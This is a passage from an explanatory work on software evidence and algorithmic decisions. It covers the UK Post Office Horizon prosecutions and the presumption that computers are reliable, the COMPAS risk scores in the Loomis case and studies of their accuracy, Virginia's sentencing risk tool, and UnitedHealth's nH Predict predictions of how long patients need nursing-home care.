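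The Post Office prosecuted other sub-postmasters using its own investigators and lawyers, as English law allows private prosecutions. Someone who couldn't pay a shortfall might enter a false cash total to keep the branch open, and that was false accounting whether or not any money had been missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, had a shortfall of about £2,000 that doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing about £36,000. It dropped the theft charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on terms that included repaying the money and not blaming Horizon.

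### Section 69 and its repeal

When Horizon arrived, the law on computer evidence was about to change. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had set two conditions for using a computer-produced document to prove a fact in court. As the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets them out, the party relying on the document had to show that:

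- there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because someone had used the computer improperly;
- the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, advised that Parliament should repeal section 69 without replacing it. The growing volume of computer evidence had made compliance difficult, and someone holding a printout from another organisation's computer might be unable to show how that computer had been working. The section could also invite technical objections. In a drink-driving case that reached the House of Lords that year, the defence objected to the breath-test evidence because the machine's clock was more than an hour slow, though nothing suggested that the clock affected the alcohol reading. The Lords rejected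 the argument, but a lower court had accepted it.

The Commission also thought section 69 missed the main sources of error. The Commission relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by a person typing in wrong data. Horizon's worst faults fit neither description, because a sub-postmaster could enter every transaction correctly and still get a plausible but false total.

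Critics dispute whether the Commission had good grounds for its advice. Stephen Mason, a barrister and longtime critic of the resulting rule, cites James Christie's study of the Commission's sources. Christie found that the Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented the main sources it cited in favour of repeal, and that its experts had wanted courts to concentrate on whether computer evidence was reliable. Mason also notes that the Post Office was among the bodies that told the Commission they wanted section 69 repealed.

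Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000. Since then the courts have applied a common-law presumption, made by judges rather than by statute, that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that it worked.

The Commission foresaw that defendants might be unable to produce evidence of a malfunction if they knew nothing about the inside of the machine. In passages that Mason quotes, it answered that very little evidence might be enough where the defendant couldn't be expected to produce more. It expected courts not to convict merely because the defence had failed to offer evidence it could not obtain.

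### Why defendants could hardly rebut it

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. If the defendant has to raise doubt about the computer's figure, but the prosecutor and its software supplier hold the records that might raise it, the court accepts the figure by default. It does so whether or not the records would have shown that the software was full of faults, because it doesn't see them.

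Fujitsu kept logs of known errors in Horizon and thousands of reports on individual incidents. It could also extract a detailed record of what had happened in a branch's system. The Post Office could request that record, but its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra. In many prosecutions it never obtained the record. Sub-postmasters had only the reports they could print from Horizon. They could say that they had taken nothing and that the figures made no sense, but their word alone could not distinguish them from someone who had stolen the money.

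Seema Misra's trial in 2010 shows how little a determined defence could do. Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, and the Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Unlike most defendants, she had a computing expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon's records but received only part of what they wanted. Shortly before the trial, a Fujitsu engineer wrote a note about a fault that could remove a discrepancy from a branch's screen while leaving it in the central accounts. The Post Office had the note but did not give it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

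Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss the same fault. Notes of the meeting recorded a concern that branches might lose confidence in Horizon and blame it for future discrepancies if the fault became widely known. The organisations that knew most about Horizon's errors therefore had reasons not to publicise them.

Horizon's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a particular shortfall was real. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month and that the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of every 1,000. It would be right 99.9% of the time but still produce ten false shortfalls a month. If thefts produced another ten, half the shortfalls investigators saw would be false. Prosecutors, like a principal who receives a gun alert, needed to know how often this kind of alarm is real. They never had that figure for Horizon, and nobody could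 have worked it out while the Post Office counted unexplained shortfalls as losses.

### What the courts and the inquiry found

The sub-postmasters obtained the records by suing as a group. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after disputing Horizon's figures, led a campaign that brought 555 claimants to the High Court. The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's error logs, but the court ordered their disclosure, and experts for both sides could finally examine them.

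In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser examined 29 alleged bugs and found that most were real. He concluded that the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its first online replacement was somewhat better but still had serious faults, while a later version was far more robust. Mason reports that Fraser found software errors, rather than theft or fraud, could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

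The judgment did not establish what had caused each claimant's shortfall. Some were doubtless caused by honest mistakes at the counter, and a few may have been thefts. But a criminal court needs proof that money was taken, and when the only evidence of a loss was Horizon's figure, a real possibility of software error meant the prosecution could not prove its case.

The Court of Appeal drew that conclusion in April 2021, when it quashed the convictions of Hamilton, Misra and 37 others. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall recorded by an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. The court also noticed that each conviction made Horizon look more reliable, and that the Post Office could cite this apparent reliability in the next case. In the previous section's experiments, people who learned the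 right answer after each puzzle overruled more of the chatbot's errors. The Post Office's feedback came from convictions that were themselves a product of Horizon's errors, so it grew more confident with experience without becoming better informed.

Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of wrongful cases at over 900. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, and public prosecutors brought most of the others. In 2024 Parliament quashed convictions by statute, without requiring individual appeals. The statute left out cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

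A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, but the organisation had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". By then, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Most had never been prosecuted but had paid shortfalls or lost their branches. The report also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The government tracks its response to the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

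### How much the presumption was to blame

The evidence that the presumption caused the convictions is weaker than one might expect, although politicians and campaigners often say it did. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the Post Office Scandal blog, is by a journalist who has followed the cases closely and knows of no proceedings against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so nobody had to argue about Horizon in their cases. Where Horizon was disputed, as in Misra's trial, prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office failed in that duty.

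A presumption can still affect cases where nobody mentions it. If a defence lawyer knows that the court will accept the computer's figure and that the client can't get the records needed to challenge it, the lawyer has a reason to advise a guilty plea. The prosecutor has less reason to check the software before bringing charges. Both effects are plausible, but transcripts would show little evidence of them, so it's hard to say how many convictions a different rule would have prevented.

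The old rule, section 69, had not reliably prevented such cases. In the 1990s, while it was still in force, some branches used Capture, a simpler accounting program that ran on individual computers and predated Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate people who suffered losses because of Capture, and in March 2026 the first appeal against a conviction based on it was on its way to the Court of Appeal. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, who helped to expose the program's faults, telling the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

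Section 69 was easier to satisfy than its wording suggests. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for the shop's till records, because a witness had to be familiar with the computer's operation but not an expert. Under that standard, a Post Office manager or a Fujitsu employee could probably have testified that Horizon was working properly, and might well have believed it.

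### The case for keeping a presumption

The practical argument for some kind of presumption is strong. Computer evidence appears in most serious fraud and sexual-offence cases and in many driving cases. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, till and speed camera was working properly, they would spend much of their time proving things that nobody doubted. The Ministry of Justice has acknowledged that such a requirement could affect how quickly courts complete cases, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports. Delays would harm defendants, who sometimes wait in prison for trial, as well as victims.

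Critics reply that other countries manage with stricter rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters for many years, quoted to the Lords a minister's summary of foreign law. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany relies on a system's output only after the system has passed formal tests, and India sets out in statute how to authenticate the evidence. He said these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. That is a fair answer to the claim that any stricter rule would be unworkable, but it doesn't show that those rules catch hidden faults. A requirement that is demanding on paper can become a routine certificate, much as section 69 did.

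Both sides could accept a rule that requires detailed proof only where there is a real dispute. In 2020 a justice minister invited the barrister Paul Marshall to propose reforms, and the next year he and eight colleagues, including Mason and several computer scientists, published recommendations. They proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors, the changes made to it and the results of any audits, which are the kind of records Misra's lawyers could not get. They would have to provide fuller proof that the evidence could be trusted only if those records gave reason for doubt. A well-run organisation should already have such records, so producing them takes little effort.

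The government was not persuaded at first. In May 2022 a minister said it had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it.

### The call for evidence and the state of reform

In January 2025 a new government opened a call for evidence, which closed that April, on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The government proposed to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely captures or records. Any reform would cover accounting programs such as Horizon, fraud-detection software and AI outputs, but not text messages, photographs, data extracted from phones or breathalyser readings.

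The boundary would keep most routine evidence out of any new procedure, but it is not clear-cut. A breathalyser generates evidence in the ordinary sense, because it calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal. The better reason for exempting breathalysers may be that they undergo official testing before the police use them, whereas nobody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu had tested Horizon in that way.

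AI raises another difficulty for any rule about whether a computer was "operating properly". PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated, because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. Such a program can run exactly as designed and still be wrong in one case in ten. A court would need to know its error rate on similar cases, which proof that it had not malfunctioned would not provide.

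Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, but she withdrew the proposal after debate. In March she proposed a more flexible version, Amendment 21, which would have abolished the presumption. Courts could then have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

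| Rule | What the prosecution must do first | What the defendant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (until 2000) | Show that the computer was properly used and working, or that any fault made no difference | Nothing until the prosecution has shown this |
| The presumption (since 2000) | Nothing | Produce evidence that the software may have malfunctioned |
| Marshall and colleagues' proposal (2021) | Disclose known errors, changes and audits | Find grounds for doubt in those records |
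| Amendment 21 (2026, withdrawn) | Satisfy the court of reliability if there is a reasonable challenge | Make a reasonable challenge |

Amendment 21 would not have required courts to examine every phone and till, but much would have depended on what counted as a reasonable challenge. Before 2019, a judge who heard only that Horizon processed millions of transactions a day might have thought a sub-postmaster had no reasonable basis for questioning it. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, asked the minister how people would make their case under any new process without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The proposal by Marshall and colleagues addresses this problem more directly, because disclosure comes before the defendant has to raise a doubt.

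Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 as well, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, had met its supporters. Arbuthnot left his meeting with the impression that Levitt intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He accepted that this might be the right course but pointed out that it would leave the presumption in place, and he asked for matching changes in civil cases. Castleton's case was civil, as were the claims against many sub-postmasters who were never prosecuted.

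The Bill became law on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament, without either amendment. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The UK government page for the call for evidence is now labelled as the work of a previous government and still includes a promise to provide a summary of the responses "in due course".

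## A secret risk score in criminal sentencing

The sub-postmasters could not check Horizon's figures because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had a similar problem when a judge cited a computer-generated risk score at his sentencing. The company that made the software treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the score had been calculated. Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court set out how judges may use such scores.

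COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, dates from 1998, and by 2018 criminal-justice agencies had used it to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed the software to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment to offer, and courts began using it at sentencing later.

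### What a score means

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that there are 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The resulting risk report is a chart with three bars, each scored from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The software labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

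The number is the person's rank within a reference population, called a norm group. The software reports which tenth of that group the person's result falls into, so someone with an 8 ranks above roughly 70% of the group and below roughly 20%.

Readers can easily mistake a score of 8 for an 80% chance of reoffending. Suppose that police rearrest 10% of a county's defendants for a violent crime within two years, and that defendants with the highest score, 10, are three times as likely as the average defendant to be rearrested for one. A defendant with a 10 would then have a 30% chance of such an arrest.

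The rank also depends on who is in the norm group. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's use of COMPAS, considered which population the state should use for comparison. The same answers can produce a higher score when compared with a low-risk group than with a high-risk one.

The ranks do carry information. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied 16,303 people on probation and found that the rearrest rate rose with each step up the scale.

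Northpointe cautioned in its own guide that the scores predict the behaviour of groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a record of breaking the terms of supervision. That person will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Group data can still inform a judgment about an individual, and a judge's own sense of who is dangerous also comes from experience with other people. If 30% of people like the defendant reoffend, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for the defendant. But the chart gives the judge a rank without that percentage or the facts that produced the rank.

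### The challenge and the ruling

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that showed him as high risk on all three bars. The report also included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison.

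The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

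Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the company weighed each factor. He also objected that the score rested on group data and took gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

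The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that he could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his record printed in the report, one of which listed 12 previous arrests. Checking them would have let him catch a wrong entry, but not a formula that gave a correct entry too much weight.

The secrecy also affected the court's reasoning. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it ranked men against men and women against women. The court did not establish which description was right, but held that using gender made the scores more accurate. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered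 to file a brief about it, but the court refused the brief over Abrahamson's dissent.

The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. This reassured the court, which concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge may well have been right, but people are bad at telling what they would have done without a piece of advice.

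The judge also said that the score had reinforced his view of the other factors. Northpointe's guide described the scores as based largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. A high score that mostly reflects a long record adds little new information, but a judge who doesn't know how the score works may take it as an independent second opinion.

### Five warnings

The ruling allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence, and any report that contains a COMPAS assessment must also carry written warnings that:

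- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk;
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
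- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Critics doubted that these warnings would change how judges use a score. The warnings include no error rate, so a judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions cannot tell whether to discount the score slightly or disregard it. A judge who sentences many people a week is unlikely to look up the studies.

Loomis's own case supports the critics. His report already warned against using the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison, but the prosecutor and the judge both cited them. The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to meet, since defendants with high scores usually have criminal records that a judge can cite. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, though a written explanation of a sentence may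 not show which the judge did.

Northpointe announced the result under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The announcement, Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions.

### COMPAS against lay people and two facts

This would matter less if COMPAS were far better than the alternatives. In 2018 Julia Dressel, a recent Dartmouth College student, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist there, compared it with people presumed to have no experience of criminal justice. Their data covered 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and included each defendant's COMPAS scores and whether they reoffended within two years. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, current charge and past offences. People recruited online each read 50 descriptions,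 predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, and learned after every answer whether they were right.

The average participant was right 62% of the time. A reanalysis of the data (Bansak, 2018, *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*) found that individual scores ranged from 38% to 80%. Each participant judged only 50 defendants, so some of that spread must be luck. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's prediction was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right on 65.2% of the same defendants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Since 48% of these defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

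Dressel and Farid also built simple statistical models. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model that used the same seven facts as the participants was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS. Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that this was "kind of obvious", because young people with many convictions are high-risk. Dressel and Farid's more complicated models did no better. The year before, a team led by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University had matched COMPAS with a set of rules about age, sex and prior convictions that could fit on a business card.

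Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid were wrong to say the product used 137 inputs. The company said that most of the items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Equivant put the real number at six. Dressel and Farid replied that the number did not affect their finding.

Equivant's correction is an odd defence, because if the risk score uses six inputs, most of the 137-item questionnaire is irrelevant to it. A questionnaire that long looks like a thorough investigation of a person's life, and a trade secret suggests a method worth protecting. Dressel said the results did not support claims that "secretive and seemingly sophisticated" tools are more accurate and fair than people. The study did not test whether the secrecy made judges trust the score more, but it showed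 that a judge who assumed the method was sophisticated would have been wrong to expect better predictions from it.

Trade secrecy therefore makes a score opaque in a way that has practical consequences. If a judge knew that a score could be closely matched using age and prior convictions, they could avoid counting the convictions twice. They could also see that youth may have raised the score, which matters a great deal if they regard youth as a reason for leniency.

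### When algorithms do better

Dressel and Farid went further and argued that their results cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending with algorithms. That claim has not held up well. Bansak pointed out that judges often need a probability, not just a yes or no, and treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as the crowd's probability. The crowd was overconfident, and ordinary statistical models gave more accurate probabilities. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* argued that the algorithm was more accurate than individual people and as good as a group of 20. The comparison with individuals is more relevant because one judge normally sentences a defendant.

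In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants under different conditions. They suspected the original design had made the task unusually easy, because participants saw only a few highly predictive facts and learned the outcome after each case. Judges, by contrast, read long files and may never learn what happened to the people they sentenced. The researchers also asked some participants to predict violent crime, which is much rarer.

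| | Share rearrested | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Lin and colleagues' simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row essentially reproduces the original result. In the second row, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they predicted too many violent crimes, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such crimes were. But predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have scored 89%, so the software's accuracy on this task is almost no evidence of how well it can pick out dangerous people.

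A better test is how well people and algorithms rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues tested this with data on another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). The data let them give some participants ten more facts, on matters such as work and drinking. In one group of people on probation, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison or jail, compared with 50% for a half chosen at random. The half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest contained 74%, and the half chosen by the researchers' own model contained 80%. In a second group the figures were closer, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but hardly improved the participants' rankings.

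Dressel and Farid answered in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that real judges and probation officers have years of experience, which may help them as feedback helped the participants. That is possible, but Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which algorithms also predicted reoffending better than judges and corrections officers did. Dressel also objected, more persuasively, that an accuracy of 65% to 70% is too low for a tool that can help keep someone in jail.

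The evidence supports using statistics to predict reoffending, at least where people get little feedback and have a lot of information to combine, but it does not support paying for a secret method. Lin and colleagues' simple model did at least as well as COMPAS in both rows of the table, and their results do not change how well the two-factor model performed. A court could publish such a model in full and let defendants dispute it.

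### How judges treat the scores

By August 2023, judges in states including Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon had some form of risk assessment available at sentencing, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023). In 2016, Kentucky law already required judges to consider the results. Judges can consider a score without following it, and the best evidence on what they do comes from Virginia, which uses a different tool from COMPAS.

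In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative punishment, called diversion, for defendants who scored below a cutoff. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were nearly alike except for the recommendation, so the recommendation probably caused any difference in their sentences. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

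The scores clearly influenced Virginia's judges, but the judges overrode them very often. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Virginia's judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, since judges seldom learn which predictions were wrong.

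In many of the departures, judges were more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4.

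This is evidence against the idea that judges simply defer to a number, though it does not show that they relied on it too little. The tool estimated who would reoffend, but a sentence is also meant to reflect what the person deserves. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust.

Judges also used their discretion in a less defensible way, showing leniency more often to high-scoring white defendants than to black defendants with the same score. The study found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but they did grow in the courts where the scores appeared to have the most influence.

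Virginia got little of what it had hoped for. The scores shifted jail and prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants without reducing the total for nonviolent offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety. Earlier research had suggested much larger benefits. In one simulation, letting an algorithm decide who stayed in jail before trial cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Such simulations usually assume that the algorithm replaces the judge, but judges in Virginia kept the final decision and had their own goals.

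Judges may also use a score to protect themselves from blame. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet sentences for these offenders fell overall. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given judges a second opinion to point to if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac offer this only as a hypothesis, but it fits the reasons Canadian judges and lawyers gave for using such tools.

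## An insurer's predictions of how long patients need care

Case managers at NaviHealth, which oversees patients' care for health insurers, reportedly had less freedom than Virginia's judges, who could depart from a risk score without a manager counting it against them. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that NaviHealth had set its case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the length projected by an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group, which owns NaviHealth, denies this, and patients and their families are suing it in federal court in Minnesota.

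The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. The dispute is over post-acute care, the nursing and therapy people receive after a hospital stay. While a patient is still in the nursing home, the insurer often decides whether to keep paying, so a patient who loses coverage must leave or pay the bill.

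### What nH Predict calculates

A case manager enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients, then estimates how long this patient will stay and sets a target date for discharge. The STAT series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes a six-page report of numbers and graphs that also covers the patient's mobility, mental capacity and medical needs.

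At the time of the series, NaviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions worked in practice, and outsiders don't know exactly how the software chooses or weighs its matches. The simplest version of the method would average the matched patients' stays. Suppose the ten closest matches stayed for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 20, 25 and 34 days. The average is 16 days, but four of them stayed longer. If an insurer had stopped paying for everyone after day 16, those four would have lost coverage for a total of 32 days.

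A nursing home could still use the average to plan its beds, and a family could use it to start arranging help at home. But the average doesn't show whether the next patient will need 9 days or 34. By the second week, a therapist who has watched the patient try to stand will often have a better idea, based on information that wasn't available on the day of admission.

The database also records how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed. Nursing homes long had a financial reason to keep patients, and many experts argue that some would have been better off at home. Tom Scully, the former head of Medicare who founded NaviHealth, complained that many patients stayed 20 days because Medicare's rules allowed it. Such stays raise the average, and stays that end because an insurer stopped paying lower it. If NaviHealth adds the stays it manages to the database, a patient who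 goes home on day 16 because they can't afford to stay will be counted as if they needed only 16 days, which could make predictions for later patients too short.

Medicare's own test for coverage is whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. The test doesn't include a typical length of stay. In a 2024 memo quoted in a post on Slashdot, the federal agency that runs Medicare likewise told insurers to "base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances".

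### Two patients and their predictions

In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. No one can predict an elderly person's recovery to anywhere near a tenth of a day. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, though her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the denial "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer had to pay for over three weeks of her care.

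Dolores Millam, who was insured by UnitedHealthcare, broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted date, her family received notice that payment had ended, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000, and lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

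Lange argues for reconsidering a machine's verdict when there is a reason the system may not have taken into account. The doctor's order is such a reason, and it isn't among the inputs STAT lists. In both cases, payment ended within days of the predicted date even though the patient plainly still needed care. The cases don't show how often the predictions are wrong, since reporters tend to hear about patients who fought a denial with a lawyer's help.

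### When a forecast becomes a target

The Association of Health Care Journalists wrote in *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) that such predictions sound good in theory for planning, but credited the series with exposing how NaviHealth set targets for its case managers. The plaintiffs in Minnesota cite the same reporting in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) for the 1% target and for the allegation that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections. UnitedHealth denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

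If there was such a target, it left almost no room for judgment, because 1% of 16.6 days is about four hours. The target may instead have applied to each case manager's average, so that long stays could offset short ones, but a case manager with 20 patients would still seldom have met it, even if every patient went home at exactly the right time. With stays as varied as the ten in the example, the average for 20 patients would typically differ from 16 days by about 1.4 days, or 9%. The variation would shrink to about 1% only across some 2,000 patients.

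A nurse may think a patient needs another ten days. If the nurse follows the software anyway, the stay counts as a success. Approving the extra days moves the average away from the projection, and the nurse must then explain the miss or make up for it by sending other patients home sooner. A nurse with little faith in the software might therefore still follow it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to overrule COMPAS sometimes, but under a 1% target, disagreement counts as poor performance.

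A target like this can also make the software look more accurate than it is. When staff arrange for stays to end near the projected date, projected and actual stays will agree closely. A manager comparing them couldn't tell whether the software had predicted the patients' recoveries or the staff had followed the software.

### UnitedHealth's account

In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that doesn't decide anything, and says two groups of staff make coverage decisions. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The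 medical director reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and, according to the company, doesn't rely on nH Predict.

Coordinators use the predictions to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment before the patient leaves. They also use the predictions to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the company says the coordinator's clinical judgment ultimately determines the schedule. It also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before care begins.

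Using a forecast to schedule reviews is reasonable, and scheduling a review is not the same as denying care. But the date of a review can affect its result. Suppose two equally ill patients have predicted stays of 15 and 30 days, and a coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. The first patient faces a possible denial about two weeks before the second, even if the medical director never sees either prediction. If the coordinator also has a target to meet, they have a reason to refer the first patient's case to the medical director instead of approving more time. So the software could strongly influence who is denied coverage even if only doctors make the denials.

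Records from Walter's case fit less well with the company's account. According to documents STAT obtained, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth had not yet bought NaviHealth or used its services, so the records don't show that those who reviewed UnitedHealth's patients also used the prediction as a reason.

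### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

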